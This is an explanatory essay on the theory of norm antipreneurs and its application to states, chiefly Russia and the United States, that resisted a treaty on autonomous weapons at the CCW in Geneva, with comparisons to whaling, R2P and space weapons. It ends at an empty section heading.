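# Norm antipreneurs and state resistance to a ban on autonomous weapons

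## What a norm antipreneur is

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have argued about whether to ban such weapons, mostly at meetings in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a UN framework treaty with 128 parties in 2026. Its rules on particular kinds of weapon are in separate protocols, and the parties can add new ones. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes unless a party objects. Many states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and several others have stopped or slowed one.

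A norm antipreneur is, roughly, an actor who defends an established international norm against others who want to change it. Bloomfield set out the idea in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), using examples mainly from whaling and humanitarian intervention. In 2017, he and Shirley Scott published an edited book of further cases. The 2015 article does not discuss the CCW or autonomous weapons.

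### The life cycle of a norm

In this literature, a norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, here mostly states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of how norms spread, describes three stages that a successful norm goes through.

During norm emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" draw attention to a practice, give it a new name and try to persuade governments that it is wrong. The standard example is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found the Red Cross. If the entrepreneurs win over enough states, a norm cascade follows, in which other governments quickly adopt the norm, often without a campaign at home, because they want legitimacy, to belong and to be well thought of. The last stage is internalisation, when people stop arguing about the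 norm. Hardly anyone now debates, for example, whether medical staff should have immunity in war.

The tipping point comes between a norm's emergence and its cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink say norms rarely reach it before a third of all states have adopted them. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached 60 states in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. Some states also matter more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm's promoters cannot achieve their goal without it. For landmines, a country that neither made nor used them was not critical, but Britain and France were, because both produced them. Both came to support the ban in mid-1997. The cascade happened even though the United States refused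 to join.

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that many norms never reach a tipping point and that every new norm has to compete with older ones. The temperance movement never reached a critical mass, although it shared many of its campaigners with the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage. Bloomfield acknowledges that Finnemore and Sikkink allowed for competition between norms, but he complains that they had a theory of the people who push for change and none of the people who stop it. He also complains that later scholars mostly picked cases in which the norm had won, so their studies covered resistance, if at all, only as something that was defeated. In the "spiral model" of human rights change that Risse, Ropp and Sikkink published in 1999, a government under pressure can deny the charges, offer concessions or crack down on its critics, but it never argues back on principle.

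A scholar who studies only successful campaigns cannot tell why they succeeded, since failed ones may have had the same features. Bloomfield adds that the norms studied were mostly liberal and Western, so the literature became a story of enlightened campaigners leading everyone else forward. He does find exceptions, such as Rodger Payne's account of how opponents of global labour standards, mainly in developing countries, recast the campaign as protectionism by the rich North and largely defeated it.

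### Four roles

Bloomfield defines antipreneurs as "actors who defend the entrenched normative status quo against challengers", the exact opposite of entrepreneurs. Both are ideal types, and he places other roles between them. The idea of a continuum came from Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn, who had studied the fight over financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Some global banks resisted new rules outright, with scare stories and lavish lobbying. Accounting firms, rating agencies and media companies worked more quietly, for instance by promoting "moral" financial products, such as religious or environmental ones. The resulting reforms adjusted the system of market self-regulation but did not replace it.

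Bloomfield's spectrum starts with the pure entrepreneur, who wants a new norm and agrees with its other promoters on its content. A competitor entrepreneur also wants a new norm but disputes its scope or content. Brazil was one in 2011, when it proposed "responsibility while protecting", a refinement of the rules for armed humanitarian intervention. A creative resister would rather keep the old norm but makes some concessions, because events force it to or the campaigners have partly persuaded it. The pure antipreneur, at the other end of the spectrum, denies that anything needs to change and concedes nothing. Bower and Lantis later revised the scheme, but these four roles are its core.

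The competitor entrepreneur and the creative resister are the hardest to tell apart. Both may come to a negotiation with a text weaker than the one the campaigners want, but the competitor believes that a new norm is necessary, while the resister is trying to concede as little as possible. Bloomfield also distinguishes them by background, since competitors come from roughly the same "normative community" as the entrepreneurs, meaning a group with similar values and a similar reading of history, and resisters do not. An observer cannot directly see what either believes or which community it belongs to. Bloomfield himself could not tell whether the financial firms that gave way were making a tactical retreat or had come to think that some reform was due.

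### Why defenders tend to win

A norm entrepreneur has to win two arguments, that the present norm causes a moral problem and that the proposed norm would solve it. A defender of the present norm can block the change by winning either argument. Bloomfield calls these the defender's strategic advantages.

Denying the problem is the easier course. Bloomfield draws on Jeffrey Legro's work on how policy ideas change. Most people favour what already exists and reconsider it only after a failure that is both large and far from what they expected. After smaller or more predictable failures, they make do. A defender of the status quo can therefore dismiss campaigners as alarmists, and the burden of proof falls on the campaigners, who are usually warning of something that has not yet gone badly wrong.

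If campaigners establish that there is a problem, defenders can still try to discredit the solution by finding fault with the draft norm and calling its authors dreamers or dangerous radicals. They have an advantage because states have already invested in the existing arrangement, while the new norm is untested and certain to cause some disruption. Legro found that even a failed orthodoxy usually survives unless a credible replacement with its own social support is already available.

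The tactical advantages are particular moves inside institutions, such as preventing precedents. International law is sparse, and much of it is customary, meaning that it develops from what states do and the reasons they give for doing it. A new norm therefore gains strength each time somebody applies it, and a defender can keep it weak by preventing its use. States can withhold consent from the International Court of Justice, which has no jurisdiction without it. They can also hold a sham trial at home to keep out the International Criminal Court, which may step in only where national authorities do not prosecute. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann had argued that disputes over how to apply a norm usually strengthen it, because the parties learn what it requires. Bloomfield replies that they failed to separate old norms from new ones. An old norm can survive such a dispute and become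 clearer, but a new one that loses its first few cases may never get established.

Defenders may also be able to act as veto players, a term Bloomfield takes from George Tsebelis. The clearest example is the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which protects their close allies as well as themselves. It has also protected the Council from reform. The responsibility to protect (R2P) is the norm that outside states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Before the UN's 2005 World Summit, R2P's supporters asked the permanent members not to use their vetoes where no vital interest was at stake. They also made the much smaller request that Council members declare their positions before a vote. Both proposals were dropped early in the negotiations.

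The remaining tactics are delay and sowing confusion. In 2007 a mission from the UN Human Rights Council wrote a harsh report on Darfur that used language close to R2P's. Sudan rallied the Arab and Asian groups to block discussion of it, and the Council turned to a different group of experts, whose report left R2P out. When Western states tried to have the Security Council apply the norm to Darfur, China replied that states still understood it differently and that the General Assembly should keep discussing it until a broad consensus emerged. The same year Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked for a special adviser on R2P and extra staff resources, but opponents in the Assembly's budget committee delayed the request until 2010. None of these moves ended the norm, and Ban eventually got the money, but each caused years of delay.

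All of this assumes that the norm under attack is entrenched. According to Bloomfield, a norm can become entrenched because states have written it into treaties, court rulings and an organisation's decision procedures, or simply because they have acted on it for a very long time. Long practice is enough to give a defender the strategic advantages of inertia and precedent. The tactical advantages, such as being able to stall a committee, come from formal institutions. States have tended to protect their sovereignty by building institutions that require consensus, a supermajority or the absence of a veto before anything can change, which helps even weak states to block proposals. The CCW's consensus rule is plainly one such requirement, though Bloomfield does not make the connection. He calls such advantages "power-multipliers" and does not claim that they are decisive. The landmine ban went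 through despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India.

Timing can override the other factors. Crises and shifts in the distribution of power create what Bloomfield calls windows of opportunity for both sides. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's threats against the people of Benghazi made it very hard for sceptics of R2P to oppose intervention in Libya. The Security Council authorised it, and supporters of R2P celebrated a decisive precedent. Then the operation turned into regime change, Libya fell apart, and more than a dozen states accused NATO of abusing the norm. Defenders of non-intervention now had their own precedent, and Russia and China were more willing to use their vetoes over Syria, where more than 200,000 people had died by the end of 2014.

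### Whaling

Whaling illustrates Bloomfield's argument well because some of the governments involved have held the same position for decades, while the status quo has shifted from favoring one side of the dispute to favoring the other.

A 1946 convention created the International Whaling Commission to conserve whale stocks for the sake of an orderly whaling industry. A binding Schedule to the convention sets the catch limits, and amending it takes a three-quarters majority. From the 1960s, environmental activists attacked whaling as immoral and unsustainable, and they eventually won over the governments of former major whaling countries such as the United States and Australia. The three-quarters rule still allowed Japan, Norway and others to defend the old norm. Proposals for a ten-year moratorium failed in 1972, 1973 and 1974, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*.

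So the anti-whaling side changed the electorate. By Bloomfield's count it raised the membership from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and Japan and its allies failed to bring in recruits of their own. On 23 July 1982 the Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, the figures in EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. (A second reference article from EBSCO puts the membership that year at 37, which matches the number of states in the tally.)

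Bloomfield describes the threshold as 75 per cent of members, but the text of the convention on GovInfo requires three quarters of "those members voting". The difference decided the 1982 vote, because the 25 votes in favour were 78 per cent of those cast but only 68 per cent of the 37 states. If two of the five abstainers had voted no, the moratorium would have failed. Recruiting new members would not have been enough, since 22 newcomers against 17 old members make only 56 per cent. The campaign also had to convert some of the old members. The timing also helped. Stocks were falling so fast in the 1970s that even the whaling states accepted the need for strict quotas, industrial chemistry had made whale oil dispensable, and environmentalism was rising in the rich countries.

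After 1982 the two sides switched roles. The pro-whaling governments became the entrepreneurs, Australia and New Zealand became antipreneurs, and the three-quarters rule now protected the ban. Japan, too, began to recruit allies. Bloomfield, writing when the Commission had 89 members in two roughly equal camps, estimated that Japan would need about 45 more allies if no member changed sides and no new opponents joined.

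That sum is wrong. Suppose 44 members favour whaling, 45 oppose it, everyone votes, and *n* new members join on the pro-whaling side. The motion carries if

(44 + *n*) / (89 + *n*) ≥ 3/4,

which gives *n* ≥ 91. With the even split tilted the other way, 45 in favour and 44 against, the answer is 87. Japan would have needed about 89 recruits, as many as the Commission's whole membership, out of the hundred or so states that did not already belong. Forty-five would have brought it to two thirds. The correction helps Bloomfield, because it makes the defenders' advantage about twice as large as he thought. Real votes are looser than this, since absences and abstentions lower the bar. Near the end of the 2024 meeting only 57 governments had the right to vote, out of 88 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

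The defenders entrenched the ban further in 2014, when Australia won a case at the International Court of Justice against Japan's "scientific" whaling in the Antarctic. But an entrenched norm does not bind every state. Norway had lodged a formal objection in 1982 and so remained free to hunt. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with its own objection and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts these three as the remaining whaling nations. The moratorium has thus held as a Commission rule for forty years, but the states that most wanted to hunt whales do so lawfully because it does not bind them.

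The dispute continues in the Commission without Japan. At the meeting that ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a draft resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reported that the draft was withdrawn on the last day. The resolution needed only a simple majority, but lifting the ban would still have required a three-quarters majority. The Commission also rejected a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, as it had at several earlier meetings. On that question the conservation side wants the change, and the three-quarters rule works against it. In Bloomfield's scheme, a government's role depends on the particular norm and the round of the dispute, so one government can hold two roles in the same week.

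### Are both sides entrepreneurs?

Clifford Bob's *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012) had already given a different account. It follows the international battles over gay rights and gun control, in which conservative religious groups and the gun lobby built networks across borders much as human rights campaigners do. Bob argues that each network sets out "both to make and unmake policy". Each builds coalitions, looks for a friendlier forum, tries to split the other camp and smears its leaders. When one side frames an issue persuasively, the other attacks the frame. If that is right, defenders have no separate role, and both sides are entrepreneurs with opposite aims. Bob concedes that changing a policy is harder than keeping one, but he denies that this sorts the actors into types, because such conflicts seldom have a clear beginning or end and all sides eventually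 use every tactic.

Bloomfield replies that Bob chose issues on which no international norm was firmly institutionalised. Neither side had an established norm to rely on, so the two sides naturally looked alike. When a norm is entrenched, the dispute starts when somebody challenges it, and some tactics are available to only one side or work much better for it. Bloomfield takes the idea of distinct rounds of dispute from Wayne Sandholtz's history of wartime plunder. Britain argued against the old right to plunder after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, and in 1945 the Western Allies upheld the rule against plunder when the Soviet Union wanted to strip Germany.

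The whaling case partly supports both Bob and Bloomfield. Over fifty years, both camps packed the Commission with allies, as Bob would expect and Bloomfield admits. But the tactic was much harder for Japan, which moved second. The anti-whaling side got its majority with 22 new members and some converts, while Japan would have needed about 89. Bob's model doesn't account for this difference in position. The two disagree about which cases each model covers, as Bloomfield more or less says. He tentatively puts Bob's rival entrepreneurs in the middle of his spectrum and allows that Bob's may be a parallel model for a different class of cases. Anyone who wants to call a state an antipreneur must therefore first show that there is an entrenched norm for it to defend.

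Bloomfield uses "norm antipreneur" as a "neutral-descriptive category" that can apply to any actor, Western or not, liberal or not. One of his examples of a norm entrepreneur is the George W. Bush administration, which, in Ryder McKeown's account, promoted norms more permissive of torture. By Bloomfield's definition, a government that defended the existing prohibition on torture would have been the antipreneur, and it could have used the same appeals to precedent and procedural blocks as the opponents of R2P. Some changes are for the worse, and Bloomfield says resistance to them can be "enlightened".

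## How states resisted a ban in Geneva, 2014 to 2021

The political scientist Charli Carpenter applied the new term to autonomous weapons before the Geneva talks had started. In 2014 *New Scientist* reported that Russia would post armed robots around its missile bases with no human in control. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter suggested that Russia might be playing the "norm anti-preneur", a phrase borrowed from the title of a conference working group. Mark Gubrud, who also wrote about military robots, objected that nobody had quoted a Russian official on the point, and that American, Israeli and South Korean weapons already had fully autonomous modes. Carpenter conceded that Russia might not be a good example.

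### The first talks

CCW parties held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. The meetings' mandate did not specify an outcome, according to the Russian PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024). Delegations also could not agree on what they were discussing. The United States insisted in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (April 2016) that the subject was "future weapons", and excluded drones, homing torpedoes and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis.

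In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) with a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons but not to negotiate. At the same conference China supported a binding protocol on their use. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) points out that China's model was the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had fielded it. But China did not define the weapons it meant.

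The GGE first met in November 2017. Russia announced that it would not observe any ban, moratorium or regulation, and several people at the meeting told Defense One (2017) that the way it was run made progress on a definition nearly impossible, which suited Russia. Digital Watch reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* that the experts did agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to all weapons, and that states remain responsible for the ones they deploy. By then 22 states wanted a ban, but Bode and Huelss observe that none of them was a major developer of the technology.

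At the next session, in April 2018, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), the NGO coalition pressing for the ban. About two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for new law "at this time". China told the campaign that it would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production.

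### November 2018

The parties' annual meeting that November considered a proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile to urgently negotiate a binding treaty that would keep "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. That week, El Salvador and Morocco joined the states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 28. The figure comes from a campaign press release, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Handful of Countries* (2018).

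Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support negotiating a treaty in the CCW or anywhere else. Klare's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* reports that Russia then blocked the consensus needed for a negotiating mandate. None of the 88 countries present objected to more talks, so the meeting agreed to continue them, but with no clear objective. Acting alone, Russia also got the 2019 talks cut from ten days to seven, with five in March and two in August.

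Bloomfield did not write about this meeting, but it included a clear example of what he calls a veto player, and the three lost days are a small example of delay. Because of the consensus rule, the other four opponents did not have to block anything once Russia had objected, so it is unknown whether South Korea or Australia would have done so alone. France and Britain are on the campaign's April list but not its November one, perhaps because refusing to open negotiations now is a weaker position than refusing a treaty in any forum.

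Besides the veto, limited support was also an obstacle to a ban. The 28 states in favor made up about one in seven UN members, less than half the share that Finnemore and Sikkink give as the usual tipping point for a norm, which is one third of states.

### The guiding principles

The 2019 sessions produced eleven "guiding principles", which the CCW parties adopted in November. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that this version added only one paragraph to a list from 2018. The new paragraph provides that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law.

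At the August session, Russia and the United States repeatedly refused to include the stronger phrase "human control" in the report, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*. Russia also called it "premature" to discuss the dangers of these weapons "until they're produced". By then, Jordan had become the 29th state to back a ban.

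In Bloomfield's terms, agreeing to the principles looks like creative resistance, since the principles acknowledged the subject but created no new obligation. They also gave opponents a text to cite. Under principle (h), states should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL. The United States had already quoted this principle from the 2018 list in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), and quoted it again in September 2020 in *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020). In the later paper it added that "form must follow function", so it was too early to decide whether the talks should end in a treaty. Russia's position still built on the eleven principles years later, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Many states had hoped the principles would lead to a treaty, but the principles had become part of the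 status quo that opponents were defending.

### The Sixth Review Conference

Most of the states that spoke at the GGE's session in September and October 2021 wanted new law. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 20 such states, in addition to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries. Other states, most prominently India, Russia and the United States, said existing law was enough. Portugal suggested compiling existing law in a non-binding compendium, which would not rule out a later treaty. Several opponents of a treaty took up the idea, but the Philippines called it a "distraction".

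In December the experts reportedly made progress on the outline of a legal measure, but Russia and other opponents stopped them from submitting a report (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). The Review Conference, which meets about every five years and can set a new course, ended on 17 December without a negotiating mandate. It told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave it ten days in 2022, half the twenty scheduled for 2021. The American delegate called this "a dream mandate" for everyone because it ruled nothing out (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*), but it also committed no state to a treaty. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the close that they would consider negotiating in another forum. One such forum is the UN General Assembly, where a majority can carry a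 vote.

### Denying the problem

States that opposed a ban explained their positions in working papers, and the American papers are the most detailed. Their arguments fit fairly well into Bloomfield's two strategies, which are to deny that the present norm causes a problem and to discredit the proposed replacement.

The legal argument against a ban is that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons". That law places duties on people. A commander must attack only military targets (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected (proportionality), and must take feasible precautions. No rule requires the weapon itself to make these judgements, and homing missiles have never been required to make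 them. Whoever uses an autonomous weapon unlawfully is responsible, and so is the state.

The argument against a ban also relies on weapons reviews. Before the Pentagon acquires a weapon, its lawyers check whether a treaty or customary law bans it, and whether it is "inherently indiscriminate", meaning that nobody could use it lawfully under any circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review new weapons. The United States is not a party but calls such reviews best practice. Russia, which is bound by Article 36, saw no need for a universal mandatory review mechanism.

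The American paper of 2019 applied this reasoning to three uses of autonomy:

- An operator fires a missile at an air-defence battery, and the missile recognises the battery's radar signal and steers itself there. The law applies much as it does to an unguided missile.
- A machine tells the operator what a possible target is. Whether the operator may rely on it depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information is available and how urgent the decision is.
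- A commander switches on a system that will attack targets nobody has yet identified, such as incoming rockets. The commander can still act lawfully if the system is reliable enough and the expected risk to civilians is not excessive. Anti-tank mines already work this way.

The two sides disagree mainly about the third use. Human Rights Watch argues that a small change in the facts can make an attack unlawful, as when a soldier in uniform is wounded or tries to surrender, so a person has to judge at the moment of attack. The United States holds that a person can judge beforehand. That is persuasive for rockets and tanks, which are most of the American examples. The paper also mentions a system that would attack enemy forces entering an area, and argues that it could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. That may be true, but the comparison does not show how the machine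 would recognise a surrender.

The opponents went further and argued that autonomy could save civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways: munitions that disarm themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better forecasts of a weapon's effects, more accurate targeting, and less need for soldiers to return fire immediately. It cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years and hundreds of American sorties until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons also permit smaller warheads. Russia made the same case in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It added that machines reduce the harm caused by an operator's mental state or "ethical, religious or moral values", though many supporters of a ban would count an operator's moral values as a safeguard.

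Much of the American evidence is weak because it concerns other weapons. The paper cites homing missiles and a defensive gun that shoots down rockets, though in 2016 the United States had told the CCW that homing munitions and existing defensive systems were not lethal autonomous weapons. A laser-guided bomb follows a beam that somebody aims, and Russia's working definitions class it as a munition under human control. These examples show that precision can spare civilians, but not that letting a machine choose the target does so. They do give a fair reason to avoid drafting a ban so broadly that it would cover guided weapons too.

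### Discrediting the solution

Russia objected to a treaty mainly because nobody could say what it would cover. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". It argued that a definition must describe the types of weapon and the conditions for producing, testing and using them, allow for future development, and make sense to scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Russia also doubted that states should define the weapons by their ability to identify and strike targets, because that would cover systems already in service.

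Defining autonomous weapons is a serious drafting problem, and opponents of a ban did not invent it. Bode and Huelss report that Britain and the United States used very different definitions. Britain's required a system to understand "higher-level intent", which excluded practically anything an army could soon field. But Russia's conditions are hard for any text to meet, and the consensus rule let Russia decide whether a draft had met them. The United States preferred to list characteristics instead of negotiating a definition, as the title of its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) suggests, so it was mainly Russia that treated the lack of a definition as a bar to progress.

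The claim that a ban was premature fits both of Bloomfield's strategies. If no such weapon exists, there is no harm to correct, and nobody knows enough to write the rule. In 2017 Russia gave "the lack of working samples" as the main difficulty, and in 2021 it still thought it was too early to negotiate rules of conduct. It warned that hasty rules could hold back civilian robotics and AI, and that states would sort weapons into "good" and "bad" to suit their politics. Britain, according to Lawfare, doubted that such weapons would ever exist.

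Russia's two objections reinforced each other. It wanted the talks to cover only fully autonomous systems and exclude existing ones. Under that definition, the weapons would remain a future technology almost regardless of what armies deployed. By the end of 2021, a UN report had found that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had probably hunted fleeing fighters in Libya without human direction. The report did not change Russia's position, as one would expect from Legro's work on policy ideas.

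Russia said it was committed to human control, but it wanted each state to choose the form. It dismissed "meaningful human control" as a phrase that had little relevance to law and would politicise the talks. It also opposed taking the subject to any other forum. Klare reports that Russia and the United States both favoured a voluntary code of conduct over a treaty, but the claim about Russia is hard to reconcile with its September paper. On Bloomfield's spectrum, Russia in 2021 was close to a pure antipreneur, while the United States was nearer to a creative resister because it was willing to discuss good practice at length.

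### A thesis on the antipreneurs

*Antipreneurial behavior in conflict over norms*, a student thesis listed in a Swedish database, applies Bloomfield's concept to these talks. Its abstract describes a case study analysing the content of documents related to the CCW meetings from 2014 on, but doesn't list the documents or states. According to the abstract, the antipreneurs blocked formal negotiations, treated weapons reviews as sufficient regulation, and tried to present the relationship between AI and IHL favourably. All three patterns are easy to find in the working papers and the decisions of 2018 and 2021.

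The thesis also concludes that this behaviour put the norm entrepreneurs on the defensive and did lasting damage to their demand for a preventive ban. The evidence for that is mixed. The number of states calling for a ban rose from 22 to 29 between November 2017 and August 2019, and by 2021 most states that spoke wanted a treaty. But by then Human Rights Watch had moved to asking for bans on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest, which could be a retreat under pressure or better drafting.

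Some states behaved ambivalently, and the thesis does not class them as either entrepreneurs or antipreneurs. The abstract doesn't name them, but China is an obvious candidate. It asked for a binding protocol in 2016, supported banning only the use of autonomous weapons in 2018, and took no clear position in 2021 on whether IHL was adequate. Kahn reports that it also wanted a definition narrow enough to exclude much of its AI-enabled equipment. China's statements in Geneva could be those of a competitor entrepreneur with a different treaty in mind, or of a resister that had found an easy way to look cooperative.

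### What was the entrenched norm?

An antipreneur needs an entrenched norm to defend, but there was no specific international rule on autonomous weapons. The best candidate is the general permission for states to develop and use any weapon that the law does not forbid, as long as they obey IHL when using it. American weapons reviews start from that assumption. States have long acted on it, IHL is written into treaties, and the CCW's consensus rule protects the arrangement from change. That meets Bloomfield's test for entrenchment, although he was thinking of more definite norms, such as non-intervention.

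Campaigners could answer that the old norm supports a ban. Human Rights Watch argues that human beings have always made the decision to use force, so handing it to machines would break with custom. It also invokes the Martens Clause, under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. On this view, the states building the weapons are the ones challenging the norm. Russia replied in 2021 that humanity and public conscience are not sufficient grounds for a ban by themselves. A difficulty with the appeal to custom is that humans made these decisions largely because no machine could. States did use devices that could attack without a further human decision, such as mines, and later banned some kinds by treaty.

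Bode and Huelss criticise the literature on norms for assuming that norms come out of public debate, and argue that they also arise from practice. Armed forces that develop, test and use a weapon settle among themselves what counts as efficient and proper. Bode and Huelss call these standards procedural norms, and argue that they can then change what the public and the law accept. For example, a machine handles information faster than its operator, so commanders have a reason to reduce the operator's role in each decision. Once one army does so, its rivals feel pressure to follow. Carpenter had similarly suggested in 2014 that a state might establish a practice before the rules exist in order to change the starting point of the discussion.

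If Bode and Huelss are right, a state can defend the old permission in Geneva while its armed forces create a new norm at home. That would make it both an antipreneur and a kind of entrepreneur. Bode and Huelss do not say this, and they cite Bloomfield only in a footnote. Their 2018 article sets out a research programme more than a finding, since it shows how a new norm might form but hardly that one had. Its main evidence comes from American drone strikes, which people control remotely, and they acknowledge that many officers dislike giving up control to software.

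The general permission therefore seems the better answer for the years up to 2021. It explains why opponents could win by preventing a decision, while 28 states with a proposal could not get one. Bob's model of two rival networks using the same tactics does not account for this asymmetry. But the permission is a thin norm, because states had no settled view that machines may choose whom to kill, and even Russia affirmed the need for human control.

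### The campaign's own strategy

In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer look for the explanation in the campaign for a ban rather than in the states opposing it. They compare how the campaign handled the issue, the actors and the institution with how earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines did. They conclude that the campaign was unlikely to get a binding instrument through the CCW because campaigners had modelled their effort on past successes and not adapted it to autonomous weapons.

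Their explanation is partly compatible with Bloomfield's. When campaigners seek a pre-emptive ban, opponents can reply that the weapon does not exist, and when they stay in the CCW, they accept the consensus rule that lets Russia block a ban. The landmine campaigners had left the CCW for a treaty process that Canada hosted. Landmines were also easier to ban. Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the 2021 conference, told Kahn that governments knew what landmines and cluster munitions could do, and so knew what they were giving up, but lacked that knowledge about autonomous weapons. He added that a country is unlikely to renounce autonomous weapons alone if it fears that an adversary will acquire them.

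Both explanations have more trouble accounting for the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 states disagreed about whether existing law covered these weapons, which were barely in prospect, so opponents could have used the arguments that Russia and the United States used later. CCW states still banned the lasers by consensus. The consensus rule and the arguments for the status quo were available in both cases, but the number of powerful states that wanted to keep the weapon differed.

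## Resistance as support for a treaty grew, 2022 to 2025

Bloomfield's four roles label a state that opposes a treaty, but they do little to describe what it does from one meeting to the next. *Contesting the heavens* (Bower and Lantis, 2023) makes this criticism, arguing that Bloomfield identified positions on a spectrum but left open who antipreneurs are, why they engage at all and which tactics they prefer. It also argues that he neglected differences in power between the two sides. Bower and Lantis revise his framework to treat resistance as a process with three strategies. Their version suits the years after 2021, when Russia and the United States both opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons but in different ways.

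### Three strategies

Rhetorical resistance includes Bloomfield's two strategies, denying the problem and discrediting the solution. An antipreneur can also try "decoupling", or breaking the link that campaigners draw between their new norm and an older, accepted one. Or it can stay vague about what it would accept, so that the other side has nothing to build on. Rhetorical resistance aims to deny the new norm political support, whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

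Procedural resistance uses an institution's own rules. In a body that works by consensus, a state can withhold its consent. It can also slow a meeting with objections and rights of reply, and it will oppose moving the issue to a forum that decides by majority vote.

Behavioural resistance consists of a state's actions rather than its arguments. In its most confrontational form, a state openly does what the new norm would forbid, such as developing the weapon. The least confrontational form is a defensive concession, such as voluntary limits offered in the hope of avoiding binding ones. Bower and Lantis count an action only if the state publicly connects it to the dispute. They exclude the United States' shooting down of one of its own satellites in February 2008, which many analysts saw as a show of strength, because American diplomats described it as a safety measure and never tied it to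 their objections to a treaty.

### The space weapons case

Bower and Lantis developed the scheme by studying American resistance since 2000 to a treaty on space weapons. They mention autonomous weapons only as a comparison for later research. They identified every meeting on space weapons in the Conference on Disarmament (which works by consensus), the UN committee on peaceful uses of outer space, and the General Assembly (which decides by majority). They then read every American statement and the main official documents, sorted them by the substance of the policy, and did the same for some of the Chinese and Russian statements. They aimed to interpret this record rather than test hypotheses against it.

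In the first of the three episodes, China and Russia proposed in 2002 to ban weapons in orbit. The Bush administration replied that there was "simply no problem in outer space for arms control to solve", and persuaded the Conference to discuss the subject without a mandate to negotiate. The second episode began in 2008, when China and Russia tabled a full draft treaty. The United States now objected to the text itself, saying that it did not define a space weapon, did not cover missiles fired from the ground, and had no binding verification. The sponsors later accepted many of these points and offered to settle them in negotiation, but the United States did not change its position or suggest any amendments.

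The third episode is American support for voluntary transparency measures, which Bower and Lantis interpret as a way to draw attention away from the treaty. The United States opposed a binding treaty throughout, but it voted against the yearly resolution on transparency measures from 2005 to 2008, abstained for two years, voted for it from 2011 to 2017, and voted against it again from 2018 to 2020.

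Russia is close to a pure antipreneur on autonomous weapons but an entrepreneur on space weapons. In November 2025 France, Britain and the United States again objected that the draft space treaty does not define a weapon in outer space, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had been making much the same complaint about autonomous weapons since 2018. Both objections may be right, but how much a state insists on a definition seems to depend on whose weapons the treaty would restrict.

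China and Russia also refused to take their space treaty out of the Conference on Disarmament, because they wanted to keep their vetoes there. This makes one of Bower and Lantis's indicators, insistence on a consensus forum, less reliable. A state may insist on such a forum to defend the status quo, or because it wants a veto in any negotiation, including one it started.

### Limits of the concept

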